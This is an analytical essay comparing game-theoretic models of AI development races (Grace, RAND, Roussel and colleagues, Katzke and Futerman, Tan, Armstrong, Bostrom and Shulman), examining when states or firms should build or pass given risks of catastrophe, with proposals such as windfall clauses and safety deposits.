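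The size of the prize, which made no difference in the suicide race, matters again once there is some chance of survival. The threshold for following a rival depends on the ratio of *c* to *w*, and Grace's ratio of one to ten makes the game a suicide race over a wider range of *p* than a larger prize would. A government that valued the prize at a thousand times the cost of its project would follow a rival as long as *p* was below 99.9 per cent. At a million times the cost, it would follow for a one-in-a-million chance of survival. For a player who values the prize this highly, the game remains a suicide race only when doom is almost certain.

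### The winner's gain and the loser's loss

Grace's *w* does two jobs. It is what a lone builder gains and also what the other player loses, and the two need not be equal. A country could gain a great deal by building first and still have little to fear from a rival who got there before it. Let *g* be the lone builder's gain and *l* the lone passer's loss, both counted only if doom doesn't come. The calculations are otherwise the same. A player builds against a passer if

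*p* < (*g* − *c*)/(*g* + *D*),

and against a builder if

*p* < 1 − *c*/*l*.

The starting threshold doesn't depend on the loss, because a player can't lose to a rival who is passing. The gain doesn't affect the following threshold, because when both players build in Grace's game, each prevents the other from gaining anything.

A state that wants nothing from its neighbours has a *g* of zero. It never starts a race, however safe the technology, but if it would lose ten units if a rival won, it still follows one at any *p* below 0.9. This is Jervis's satisfied state with a chance of doom added. The opposite extreme is a state that would profit by winning but expects to be treated decently if it loses. With *g* at 10 and *l* at 2, the starting threshold is still 0.45, but the following threshold drops to 0.5, so the game is a stag hunt only in the narrow range between them.

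If *l* falls to 1.5, the threshold for following drops to one in three, which is below the threshold for starting. Between the two thresholds, the game is chicken. At a *p* of 0.4, for example, a player who builds alone gets 1, a player who passes while the other builds gets −4.9, and if both build, each gets −5.

People who argue for racing often stress how terrible it would be if the other side won. That is a claim about *l*, and it gives a reason to build if the rival is building, but not if the rival is willing to pass. The philosophy teacher who contrasted building nuclear weapons with firing them makes the same point about AI, arguing that however bad losing would be, it cannot turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma.

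The gain and the loss play separate roles only if two builders tie. The teacher's model instead assumes that one of them wins outright, at even odds. A player facing a builder then has an even chance of both winning the gain and escaping the loss, and builds if (1 − *p*)(*g* + *l*)/2 > *c*. When the gain and the loss are equal, this is the same following threshold as before. When the gain is much larger, the players may even prefer a race to mutual restraint. If *g* is 10, *l* is 4, *D* is 10 and building is free, both would rather race than have nobody build as long as *p* is below about 23 per cent, so by their own reckoning no treaty could improve on the race for either of them.

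### What the published models assume

Others have worked out similar games for a race between two states. The philosophy teacher's model, from August 2026, is the closest to Grace's. In two other models, the more cautious country can come first by luck. One is by Abraham, Kavner and Moon at RAND. The other is in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint mostly by philosophers at KU Leuven in Belgium. In both, someone always develops the technology, so passing means developing it more carefully and slowly, and building means rushing.

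| Model | Who can win | What creates the risk of doom | When mutual building stops being stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Grace** | A lone builder (two builders tie) | Anyone building | When *p* exceeds 1 − *c*/*w* |
| **Philosophy teacher** | A lone builder, or either of two builders at even odds | The winner's AI | Only when *p* is 1 |
| **Abraham and colleagues** | Either country, though building improves its odds | Anyone building, even if the careful country wins | Never |
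| **Roussel and colleagues** | Either state, though building improves its odds | The winner's AI, if the winner rushed | When doom is bad enough |

The teacher's model has no cost of building, so *c* is zero, the starting threshold becomes *w*/(*w* + *D*), and the following threshold becomes 1. The stag hunt begins at a *p* of 50 per cent if doom is exactly as bad as winning is good, 10 per cent if it is nine times as bad, and 1 per cent if it is 99 times as bad. The teacher mentions the suicide race only to set it aside, because it exists only when *p* is exactly 1, where building is weakly dominated, as in the earlier costless game.

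The teacher considers a ratio of nine to one conservative, since doom would mean at least a complete loss of human control over the future. If that is right, an agreement not to build is stable for anyone who puts doom at 10 per cent or more, and the teacher notes that Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both given figures that high. But this conclusion depends heavily on the ratio, and not everyone in a position to build would accept it. Grace mentions people who hope that AI will arrive in time to save their own generation from dying. For them, passing means giving up a very long life. Anyone's safe AI would provide that benefit, so it raises the starting threshold without changing the following threshold.

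Abraham and colleagues let *A* be the payoff to the country that reaches AGI first and *B* the payoff to the other. Two countries that make the same choice have equal chances of being first. If only one of them builds, the careful country still comes first with probability *x*, which is less than a half. Building alone therefore raises a country's chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − *x*, and each extra point of probability is worth a hundredth of the gap between *A* and *B*. Against this stands an expected cost that both countries bear if either builds. It covers misuse and war between great powers as well as loss of control, and it corresponds to *pD* here. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if

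(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *pD*,

and a stag hunt if the inequality is reversed.

For example, let *A* be 100, *B* be 20 and *x* be 0.3. Building alone then gains a country 0.2 × 80, or 16 units, before counting the possible loss from doom. If a country would lose 200 units from doom, the game is a prisoner's dilemma as long as *p* is below 8 per cent. If haste helps less, so that *x* is 0.45, the gain falls to 4 units and *p* must be below 2 per cent. The RAND report's title mentions only the prisoner's dilemma, but Abraham and colleagues say the game would change if both governments came to see the risks as greater than the advantage of being first.

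Mutual building, however, remains an equilibrium in their model at any level of risk, even if doom is certain. A country whose rival is building raises its chance of being first from *x* to a half by building too. In the example that is again worth 16 units, and both countries suffer the shared loss either way. The countries collect *A* and *B* on top of whatever catastrophe they suffer, so a country gets full credit for coming first even if everyone has died. Abraham and colleagues list this independence of the rewards from the catastrophe among their simplifications. It hardly matters at a *p* of 5 per cent, because the prize should shrink by only a twentieth. For someone who thinks doom is nearly certain, it removes the consideration that made building irrational in the suicide race.

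In another version of the model, AGI takes time to arrive and AI earns money in the meantime. Each country sticks to one choice, and after each round there is a probability *r* that AGI has not yet arrived. If *r* is 0.9, the countries can expect nine rounds of ordinary returns before it does. If a lone builder earns one unit more per round than it would if both countries passed, mutual passing is stable only when *pD* exceeds 25 units, the earlier 16 plus nine. With doom at 200 units, the starting threshold therefore rises from 8 per cent to 12.5 per cent. If careful development earns more, the threshold falls instead. When the countries can also respond to each other's earlier choices, the threat of a permanent race can help keep both passing, as it did in the repeated arms race.

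### When a careful state can still win

In Grace's game, a player who passes cannot affect the danger once the rival has built. Roussel and colleagues change this by making the danger depend on who wins. The winner's AI is safe if the winner passed, but carries a 15 per cent chance of doom if the winner built. A safe victory is worth 1, a safe defeat is worth 1 − *w*, and doom is worth −*D*. The probability of doom is fixed, but its size, *D*, varies.

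A state's chance of winning depends on its lead in capability and on σ, which measures how loosely victory follows capability. A state that builds while its rival does not multiplies its odds of winning by *e* raised to the power 0.15/σ. With σ at 0.1, one of the values that Roussel and colleagues use, the odds rise about four and a half times. If the two states are equally capable, this raises the lone builder's chance of winning from 50 per cent to about 82.

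Those 18 per cent are why passing can be the better choice even against a rival who builds. If both states build, the chance of doom is 15 per cent. If one passes, doom can occur only if the other wins, so the chance falls to about 12.3 per cent. Passing therefore lowers a state's chance of winning by 32 percentage points and the chance of doom by 2.7 points. If the winner takes everything (*w* = 1) and doom is five times as bad as a safe victory is good, building is better, with an expected payoff of −0.33 against −0.43 for passing. If doom is ten times as bad, passing is slightly better, at −1.04 against −1.08.

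So *D* no longer drops out of the comparison when the rival builds, and a bad enough doom can make mutual building unstable. For two equally capable states, the formulas give three ranges:

- When *D* is below about 1.6, both states build. Roussel and colleagues call this world Preemption. It includes the prisoner's dilemma.
- When *D* is between about 1.6 and 8.9, each state does best by matching the other. They call this stag hunt Trust.
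- When *D* is above about 8.9, each state passes whatever the other does. They call this Safe Harmony, and it has the incentives of a suicide race.

Their remaining world, Subversion, requires one state to be well ahead. Suppose the front-runner would win 88 per cent of the time if both made the same choice. It would still win about 62 per cent if it passed while the laggard built, so it has little need to take risks. The laggard can raise its chance of winning from 12 to about 38 per cent by building alone. When *D* lies between about 1.4 and 3.6, the front-runner passes and the laggard builds. Below that range both build, and above it both pass. A lead can thus make one state more careful and its rival the main source of danger, which a game between identical players cannot show.

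Roussel and colleagues describe passing as a moratorium, a temporary halt to maximise safety, but in their equations a state that passes is still in the race, slowed by its precautions. A state that actually stopped could not beat a builder, and its restraint would not lower the chance of doom. If its chance of winning is zero instead of 18 per cent, building is again the better reply to a builder, however large *D* is. Their result therefore supports careful development against a reckless rival more strongly than it supports stopping outright while the rival carries on. It does not change the case for a mutual halt in Grace's stag hunt, because a state that halts along with its rival is not relying on winning.

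They also interpret σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible. Doubling it to 0.2 lowers the boundaries of the Trust range from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 0.8 and 2.2, and they conclude that such uncertainty favours restraint. But the two states' chances of winning add up to one however large σ is, so one of them always builds superintelligence. Raising σ instead reduces how much a state gains by hurrying. A state that builds alone against an equal rival wins about 68 per cent of the time when σ is 0.2, down from 82 per cent at 0.1. The sounder conclusion is that states have less reason to take risks when haste does little to improve their chances.

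### Where the numbers come from

The 15 per cent probability comes from surveys of AI researchers. Roussel and colleagues report that median forecasts of human extinction are often around 5 per cent, but that in a survey of more than 2,700 researchers, between 38 and 51 per cent saw at least a one-in-ten chance of a disaster on that scale. Respondents to an older survey put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 31 per cent. Many respondents presumably expected some racing, but their forecasts don't show how much of the danger haste would add. In the model, all of the danger comes from haste, because a careful winner has no chance of causing a catastrophe. A careful state's 18 per cent chance of winning is therefore little reassurance to someone who thinks that careful development with present methods would also end in doom.

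Roussel and colleagues judge the size of doom by what people believe, because states act on their perceptions. They argue that the perceived harm from losing control is rising. Their evidence includes a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, which drew over 30,000 signatures, the declaration on AI risks signed by 28 countries at Bletchley Park that November, and the government safety institutes that followed. Much of this evidence dates from 2023 and 2024, and a government can found a safety institute while still racing. *The Selfish Moratorium*, a plain-language essay based on the paper, grants that current investment and rhetoric suggest the major powers still expect more benefit than harm from racing. Two of the paper's seven contributors work at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the open letter.

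In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Katzke and Futerman argue that the race is a stag hunt without estimating a probability. Their example payoffs are 10 each if both states pass, 1 each if both build, and 2 for a lone builder and 0 for a lone passer. (Their table matches the text only if the column player's payoff comes first in each cell.) The example only illustrates a stag hunt. To argue that the world is in one, they rely on three dangers of racing to superintelligence, each of which changes a different term in the general game.

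Rivals might attack a project before it succeeds, perhaps with cyberweapons or conventional strikes. An attack would hurt the attacker too, but for the builder it is a further loss that comes before any prize. If it raises *c* from 1 to 5 in Grace's game, the starting threshold falls from 0.45 to 0.25 and the following threshold from 0.9 to 0.5. No increase in *D* could affect the decision to follow as much.

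The winner may also be a small group inside the winning state. Whoever controls an AI that can defeat foreign armies can also threaten the country's own institutions, and Katzke and Futerman think a successful coup would become far more likely. This risk reduces *g*, what a state as a whole can expect from its victory. If *g* falls from 10 to 3, the starting threshold drops to about 0.15, while the following threshold does not change.

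The third danger is loss of control. The case for racing rests on the assumption that the winner gains a decisive military advantage, which makes *w* very large. But they argue that for one state's AI to overpower every rival's army and AI, its abilities would probably have to improve extremely fast around the time of the breakthrough. Methods of control developed for weaker systems might then fail, with little time to invent new ones. So the assumption that makes the prize large also makes doom more likely. None of the models above can accommodate this argument, because they treat *p* and *w* as separate numbers that can each take any value.

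Whether this is enough to stop a state from starting a race depends on how fast *p* rises with the prize. In Grace's game, raising *w* from 10 to 100 units lifts the starting threshold from 0.45 to 0.9, so the larger prize would deter a state only if it also pushed *p* above 0.9. If *D* is 1,000, the same change lifts the threshold only from about 0.01 to 0.09, and a moderate increase in risk could be enough to deter the state. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is, so their argument makes a stag hunt more plausible but doesn't establish one.

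Robin Young, a computer scientist at Cambridge, says in *Who's Driving?* (2025) that AGI development may become a prisoner's dilemma, which the right institutions could turn into a coordination game. Roussel and colleagues instead list Young with Katzke and Futerman as someone who sees the race as a trust dilemma. In Young's repeated game, developers benefit from a shared pool of knowledge that grows as more of them contribute, and those who break the rules lose access to it. The payoffs include a loss of security when rivals advance, but no loss from misaligned AI destroying everyone. Developers hold back because of what they gain by sharing and would lose by cheating, so their restraint could hold even if *p* were zero.

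*The Manhattan Trap* also gives an example of a state that fears extinction and builds anyway. In this example, the United States is about to develop superintelligence and thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will develop superintelligence, which would end in either loss of control or Chinese military dominance. Katzke and Futerman assume that states put survival first, so they count being at an adversary's mercy as just as bad as extinction. The United States therefore builds, because building carries a 10 per cent chance of the worst outcome and holding back carries a 20 per cent chance.

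Grace's game makes the same assumption, with a loss of ten units either way. The example changes if the United States thinks conquest is a tenth as bad as extinction and that China has the same 10 per cent chance of losing control. Its expected loss from a Chinese project is then 19 per cent of the loss from certain doom. If China has a 20 per cent chance of building, the United States' expected loss on the same scale is 3.8 per cent if it passes and 10 per cent if it builds. It should therefore pass unless it thinks China is more than about 53 per cent likely to build.

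## If a rival will build anyway

If China were certain to build, the United States in that example should build too, because holding back would be riskier. Grace has heard the same argument from friends who accept that nobody has a reason to race towards mutual death. They say racing is still worthwhile if there is a small chance of surviving, one's own side would make slightly better use of a victory, and the others are going to build anyway.

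*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* quotes Hunter Ash at length on another reason why fear of doom might restrain nobody. A state can own nuclear weapons without firing them, but making AGI and "firing" it are the same act. Once a rival has switched on an AGI, a country that held back cannot retaliate by building its own. Ash concluded that deterrence would work only if the probability of doom were well above 50 per cent.

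Tan (2026) has taken this argument furthest. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, he argues that the size of the catastrophe makes no difference to players in such a race.

### The cancellation effect

In Tan's game, two players are each waiting for the right moment to build. Building here means switching on a finished AGI, which ends the game. Whoever does so first is the leader and the other is the follower. The leader pays the cost *c*. If the AI is aligned, it is worth *V*, of which the follower gets a share *S* and the leader keeps the rest. If it is misaligned, which happens with probability *p*, both players lose *D*. Their expected payoffs are:

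| | Expected payoff |
|---|---|
| **Leader** | (1 − *p*)(1 − *S*)*V* − *pD* − *c* |
| **Follower** | (1 − *p*)*SV* − *pD* |

A player would rather lead than follow if the leader's payoff is the larger of the two. The expected loss from doom, *pD*, is in both payoffs, so it disappears when one is subtracted from the other. What remains is (1 − *p*)(1 − 2*S*)*V* − *c*, which is positive if

*V* > *c*/[(1 − *p*)(1 − 2*S*)].

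Tan calls the right-hand side the preemption threshold. *D* drops out of it, which he calls the cancellation effect. He expects *S* to be close to zero, because the first AGI would let its owner dominate everyone else. The threshold is then *c*/(1 − *p*).

A leader can prefer leading to following and still expect to lose by it. For building to be worthwhile in itself, the leader's payoff must be above zero, which requires

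*V* > (*c* + *pD*)/[(1 − *p*)(1 − *S*)].

This is the survival threshold, and unlike the preemption threshold, it rises with *D*. Suppose that the AI has an even chance of being aligned, that a player loses 1 unit by building, and that the follower gets nothing. If each player loses 10 units in doom, the preemption threshold is 1/0.5 = 2 and the survival threshold is (1 + 5)/0.5 = 12. If each loses 100 units, the preemption threshold is still 2, but the survival threshold is 102.

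Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the suicide region. If *V* and *D* are both 10, for example, the leader expects to lose 1 unit and the follower expects to lose 5. Each player would therefore rather build than let the other build, even though the builder expects a loss. Making doom worse widens the region because it raises the survival threshold but not the other. (Tan subtracts the thresholds in the wrong order when he proves this, but the conclusion is right.) The name resembles Grace's suicide race, but the incentives are opposite, because nobody in a suicide race has a reason to build.

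Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find a similar region with a different model, in which firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Firms expect to gain from achieving AGI when the market is below a critical size, but above that size they race even though they expect to lose by achieving it.

In an article for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, Tan writes that states will race towards a probable catastrophe because they regard guaranteed defeat as worse. His algebra does not depend on defeat being worse. A follower with no share gets 0 if the leader's AI is aligned, which is no worse than if nobody had built, and is exactly as likely to die as the leader. The result follows because holding back does nothing to reduce the danger. Adding a loss from defeat would strengthen the result. If the follower lost 2 units whenever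 the leader's AI was aligned, the preemption threshold in the example would fall from 2 to 0, and a player would build first even for a worthless prize.

### What happens if the player waits

Tan derives the preemption threshold by comparing the leader's position with the follower's. Somebody builds in both cases, so a player can't use the threshold to judge whether building is better than nobody building. Adding that case to the example, with *V* and *D* both at 10, gives the following one-shot game. Suppose that if both players try to build, each has an even chance of building first.

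| | Rival passes | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| **Pass** | 0, 0 | −5, −1 |
| **Build** | −1, −5 | −3, −3 |

This is a stag hunt. Passing is better by 1 unit if the rival passes, and building is better by 2 if the rival builds. Restraint is therefore stable inside the suicide region as long as each player expects the other to pass. Tan's two thresholds are the simple game's thresholds for following and for starting, solved for the size of the prize instead of the probability of doom. Grace's example of a stag hunt, with a prize of 10 and a 50% chance of doom, lies in the middle of Tan's suicide region.

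Tan's comparison with nuclear weapons depends on the same assumption about the rival. In his version of a nuclear standoff, a larger *D* deters a first strike because he assumes a state that doesn't strike will be left in peace. His formula for the prize that would justify a strike is identical to his formula for the survival threshold when the follower gets nothing. If he also assumed that a player who declined to build AGI would be left in peace, a larger *D* would deter building too.

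He treats the cases differently because he thinks the AGI race has already started. The RAND model by Abraham and colleagues, he says, describes the conditions before a race, when countries can still choose whether to hold back. His own describes a race under way, in which the rival's acceleration is the default and nobody can deter it. But a rival can work on AGI at full speed for years and still decline to switch it on. The comparison depends on whether the rival would switch it on if the player did not, and the pace of its research is weak evidence about that. Grace concedes that doing nothing makes little sense against an opponent known to be mistaken and racing anyway, but she thinks it is a good strategy when combined with talking to the opponent.

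A better defence of Tan's result is that *V* changes from day to day in his model, and both players may expect it to grow. If they expect it to reach 13, both would want to build on that day, because the leader would gain 0.5. But each would then have an even chance of coming second and losing 5. A player who built slightly earlier, when *V* was 11.9, would avoid that risk for a certain loss of only 0.05. The rival can foresee this and would build earlier still. The same reasoning applies until *V* is as low as 2, where the leader and follower both lose 5 and neither gains by going first. The expectation that the prize will grow large enough to justify building can therefore make both players build now, while it is still too small.

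The size of doom does matter to this argument. With *D* at 10, the unravelling starts only if the players expect *V* to exceed 12, and with *D* at 100 they must expect it to exceed 102. If they don't expect the prize ever to be worth the risk, there is no last day for anyone to pre-empt, and each can keep passing.

Progress on safety can also start the unravelling. Tan assumes that the probability of alignment after *τ* years of research is 1 − *e*^(−*λτ*), where *λ* is the speed of learning. If *λ* is 0.1 a year, the probability reaches 50 per cent after about seven years and 90 per cent after 23. With *V* and *D* both fixed at 10, building becomes worthwhile in itself after eight years, when *p* has fallen to 45 per cent. Because the players can foresee that moment, each wants to build before it. Yet both have a lot to gain by waiting longer. Once *p* falls to 10 per cent, even the follower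 loses only 1 unit, which is no more than the leader would have lost by building after seven years.

Tan concludes that voluntary agreements to pause are unlikely to work because they don't change the payoffs. But in the one-shot game, an agreement can work by changing what each player expects the other to do. A pause is less stable when the players expect building to become worthwhile later, and they also need to agree on who may build at that point and what the other will receive.

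### How likely doom is, and whose AI causes it

Only the size of doom cancels. Its probability remains in the preemption threshold, because a leader collects the prize only if the AI is aligned. Here are Tan's thresholds at two probabilities, with a building cost of 1 and nothing for the follower:

| Probability of alignment | Loss from doom | Preemption threshold | Survival threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
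| **0.5** | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| **0.5** | 100 | 2 | 102 |
| **0.01** | 10 | 100 | 1,090 |
| **0.01** | 100 | 100 | 10,000 |

A player who thinks alignment has a one in a hundred chance of working needs a prize of at least 100 times the cost of building to justify building before a rival. A high *p* therefore gives players less reason to build first, though a large enough prize can still make it worthwhile, as in Grace's game.

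This affects Tan's argument about warning shots, AI disasters that fall short of extinction. Some people hope that a warning shot would frighten governments into cooperating, as Chernobyl did for nuclear safety. Tan predicts that it would not stop the race, because a higher estimate of *D* leaves the preemption threshold unchanged. But people already know that extinction would be very bad. An accident would more plausibly lower their estimate of *p*, by showing that their methods are less reliable than they had thought. If everyone's estimate of the probability of alignment fell from 50 to 5 per cent, the preemption threshold would rise from 2 to 20, and players who expected a prize of 10 would no longer want to build, even if a rival were building.

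So far both players' AIs have been equally dangerous. Tan also considers a player who believes that its own would be safer. Let *p* be the player's estimate for its own AI and *p′* its estimate for the rival's. With no share for the follower, the advantage of leading is now

(1 − *p*)*V* − *c* + (*p′* − *p*)*D*.

Tan calls the last term the saviour premium. It is what the player gains by replacing a more dangerous AI with a less dangerous one. *D* no longer cancels, and a larger *D* now favours building. If *p* is 50 per cent, *p′* is 60 per cent and *D* is 10, the premium is 1 unit. That covers the cost of building, so the player would build before the rival even if the prize were worth nothing. If *D* is 100, a gap of one percentage point is enough. Fear of doom can therefore make the most worried player the most eager to build, if that player is sure the rival will otherwise do so. Tan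 sees this reasoning in public statements by Dario Amodei, Elon Musk and Sam Altman, who have each justified their companies' work partly by the shortcomings of others.

Both players can believe that they are the safer one, though at most one is right. For a player who admits to being less safe, the same term has a minus sign. With the two probabilities swapped, that player should let the rival go first unless *V* is above 5 (when *D* is 10) or 27.5 (when *D* is 100).

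Building first can also cancel the advantage that justified it. In Tan's formula, safety depends on the speed of learning multiplied by the time spent. Suppose a rival will build after ten years, and a more careful player learns about safety 10 per cent faster. If the careful player has to build after nine years to be first, its AI will be slightly more dangerous than the rival's would have been (1.1 × 9 is less than 10), so the saviour premium will be negative.

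### When a second builder adds risk

In Tan's game, the first player to build prevents the rival from building, so one dangerous AI replaces another. In Grace's game, both players can build, but she gives doom the same probability whether one player builds or both do. So in both games, building when the rival would otherwise build leaves the total risk unchanged, which is why *D* drops out.

This would be a strange assumption about two laboratories that each had some chance of losing control of a dangerous virus. Suppose instead that each builder's AI fails independently with probability *p*, and that a single failure destroys everyone. If the rival builds and the player passes, they both survive with probability 1 − *p*. If the player builds too, they survive only if neither AI fails, which has probability (1 − *p*)². Building therefore adds *p*(1 − *p*) to the probability of doom. As before,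 it saves the player from losing *w* if the rival's AI is safe, and it costs *c*. It is the better reply only if

(1 − *p*)(*w* − *pD*) > *c*.

With *p* at 0.5, a second builder raises the chance of doom from 50 to 75 per cent. If *w* and *D* are both 10 and *c* is 1, the player's expected payoff is −8.5 from building and −10 from passing, so building is still better. If *D* is 100, passing is better, with an expected payoff of −55 compared with −76 from building.

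The next table shows the probability of doom above which it no longer makes sense to start a race or to follow a rival into one, with *w* = 10 and *c* = 1.

| Loss from doom | Starting | Following, if a second builder adds no risk | Following, if failures are independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| **10** | 0.45 | 0.9 | 0.68 |
| **100** | 0.08 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| **1,000** | 0.009 | 0.9 | 0.009 |

If the chance that an AI kills everyone is above the figure in the last column, building is dominated, meaning that a player does better to pass whatever the rival does. When doom is a hundred times as bad as the cost of building, a player who thinks each AI has a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone should pass even if the rival is certain to build. Very few levels of risk produce a stag hunt, in which each player would pass only if the other did, because a danger large enough to stop a player from building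 before its rival is nearly always large enough to stop it from building after.

*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* assumes that the first superintelligence can defeat any later one or prevent anyone from building it, so only the winner's AI matters. Its author grants in a comment under the essay that if a loser's misaligned AI could also cause doom, mutual passing would be the only equilibrium across the entire upper range of probabilities. Abraham and colleagues also list a second accelerating country among the changes that would alter their game. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) extends another RAND model to existential risks that accumulate and finds that they could create conditions for cooperation.

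Real projects probably lie somewhere between sharing one risk and running two independent ones. Let *k* be the probability that the player's AI causes doom in a world where the rival's AI would have been safe. The condition for following a rival becomes (1 − *p*)(*w* − *kD*) > *c*. Setting *k* to zero gives the original game, and setting it equal to *p* gives independent failures. If *p* is 0.5 and *D* is 100, passing is the better reply when *k* is above 8 per cent.

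*k* might be small for two reasons. First, if both projects use the same methods and those methods cannot produce an aligned AI, both will fail, so if the rival would succeed, the player probably would too. Second, the rival's aligned AI might stop the player's AI from doing harm, which would make the player's mistakes harmless in exactly the cases where they would otherwise matter. *k* might be larger if the projects differ in ordinary ways, such as one team testing carelessly, or if the two AIs arrive too close together for either to control the other.

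The same question affects Tan's claim that his result holds for any number of players. He reasons that *D* is in every player's payoff and so cancels between any two of them. But it cancels only if the total risk doesn't depend on how many of them build. If each AI has an independent 10 per cent chance of causing doom, five builders create a 41 per cent chance and ten create a 65 per cent chance, so every player has a reason not to build.

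### Safety work that helps the rival

In Tan's model, the follower does nothing to make the leader's AI safer. Grace replied to her friends by asking whether a player facing a determined rival might do better to work on safety, since the results could help everyone. They answered that the other side might not use the research and probably had worse values. She modeled the disagreement in a spreadsheet.

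In her model, each player divides its effort between safety and capabilities. A player's chance of building AGI first depends on how much it puts into capabilities compared with the other. Its AI's safety depends on its own safety work plus a fraction of the other player's. Grace then chose numbers that seemed to favour racing:

- An unaligned AGI has only a 7 per cent chance of causing doom, and a further 7 per cent chance of locking the world into something mediocre.
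- The rival puts everything into capabilities, and has a 5 per cent chance of spoiling the future even with an aligned AGI.
- By moving all its effort from capabilities to safety, the player cuts its own chance of winning from 50 per cent to zero.
- Half of the player's safety work carries over to the rival's AI.

The player's best choice is still to put everything into safety. For a rough calculation, let the best future be worth 1, let doom and mediocre futures be worth 0, and suppose that an unaligned AGI otherwise turns out well. Without any safety work, winning is worth 0.86 to the player and losing to a rival is worth 0.82, so a race at even odds is worth 0.84. If the player works only on safety, the rival is certain to win, but the safety work raises the value of that outcome to 0.88, about halfway from 0.82 to the 0.95 it would be worth if the rival's AI were fully safe. This is better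 for the player than even a guaranteed victory without safety. On these numbers, safety work beats an all-out race as long as at least about a sixth of it reaches the rival.

Grace thinks her models are probably not very good, and small changes in plausible numbers can reverse their answer. Her example shows that a rival being determined to build doesn't decide what the player should do, because the player may be able to do research that makes the rival's AI less dangerous. This works only if the rival uses the research and the player would be reasonably content to see the rival succeed.

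*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) quantifies that last condition. In its model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and *μ* and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI works with probability equal to the winner's own *s*, regardless of the other teams' safety levels, and otherwise causes a disaster.

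A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 0 in a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team's AI works, where *e* is the teams' enmity. If *e* is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and if it is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and his colleagues leave out teams that would prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

Suppose that no team knows how capable it or anyone else is. By lowering its safety by one percentage point, a team raises its chance of winning by 1/*μ* points. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it, since it matters who wins only if the AI works. But with *n* equal teams, there is a one in *n* chance that the team would have won anyway, and in that case its AI is now a point more likely to cause a disaster. The gain and the loss balance when *s* is *μ*/(*en*), and if that is more than 1, the teams take every precaution. With *μ* at 1, the probability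 of disaster is:

| Enmity | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | 50% | 80% |
| **0.5** | 0 | 60% |
| **0.1** | 0 | 0 |

Enmity thus strongly affects how much risk the teams will accept to win. In their example of the United States and China, Katzke and Futerman counted conquest as equal to extinction, which amounts to setting enmity to 1. In this model, a government that thought conquest a tenth as bad as extinction would have no reason to skimp on safety, even against four rivals.

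Enmity also determines what a team gains from making a rival safer. A losing team's payoff is (1 − *e*) times the winner's safety. If enmity is 1, the loser gains nothing from the winner's precautions and has no reason to share its research. In Grace's spreadsheet, a good future under the rival is worth 95 per cent of a good future under the player, which corresponds to an enmity of about 0.05. Her friends replied that foreign values might be much worse, which would mean a higher enmity.

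Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that teams take more risks when they know more. For two teams with an enmity of 1 and a *μ* of 1, the probability of disaster rises from 50 to 67 per cent if they can see each other's capabilities. The more capable team always wins, but if its lead is small, it has to cut its precautions to keep the other from overtaking it. A commenter in *AI arms race*, a forum discussion of the paper, objects that each team in the model chooses its level of safety only once. A real laboratory might become much more careful if it learned that its next system could be dangerous, in which case knowing its own position would reduce the risk.

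### Changing what the winner and loser receive

Tan proposes to close the suicide region by giving the loser more or charging the winner more. As a benchmark he takes a planner who adds up both players' payoffs and so counts the loss from doom twice. In the example with *p* at 0.5 and *D* at 10, the planner would build only if *V* were above 22. (The benchmark leaves out everyone who isn't a player. A planner who counted the rest of humanity would wait for a much larger prize.)

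The follower's share must be 5/11, or about 45 per cent, to raise the preemption threshold from 2 to 22. If *D* is 100, the share must be 49.5 per cent. When the shares are equal, neither player wants to lead merely to avoid following, because both would receive the same benefits and the leader would bear the cost. Tan suggests a treaty modelled on the windfall clause, a 2020 proposal by O'Keefe and colleagues that AI firms promise to give away much of any enormous profits.

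Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, add such a promise to the model by Armstrong and colleagues. The promise lowers the firms' enmity. Suppose that enmity is 1, that firms pledge half of the prize, and that they consider money given to the agreed causes 40 per cent as bad as a disaster. Enmity then falls to 0.5/0.8, or 0.625, and a leading firm half a unit more capable than its nearest rival would raise its safety from 0.5 to 0.8. Bova and colleagues find that firms gain most from the clause when the competition is most dangerous. They propose that it take effect only once every competitor has joined, so that no firm waits for others to sign first.

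This works only if the winner keeps the promise after winning. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a firm with such a windfall might be able to disrupt legal proceedings against it. The problem is more serious in Tan's game, because he assumes the leader will dominate everyone else and so sets the follower's share near zero. A leader that powerful could refuse to hand over the 45 per cent, and a follower who foresees this will still want to go first.

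Tan adds a private liability that the leader alone owes if its AI is misaligned, so it doesn't cancel when the leader compares building with letting a rival build. A liability of *D* raises the preemption threshold to 12, the old survival threshold, and a liability of 2*D* raises it to the planner's 22. Tan admits that nobody could put up twice the cost of a global catastrophe, and that nobody would be alive to collect after an extinction. He therefore wants the leader to deposit money beforehand and forfeit the deposit if it builds without an independent safety certificate, whether or not disaster follows.

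The change of trigger is essential because doom would take the deposit anyway. The threat of losing it therefore deters a builder only if the builder might survive. If the builder does survive, losing the deposit works like a reduction in the prize, and a deposit of 20 units would raise the preemption threshold from 2 to 22. Someone must be able to make both players pay the deposit, which is easier to imagine for two firms under one government than for two governments. Tan also notes that a player who expects total dominance may think it worth losing the deposit.

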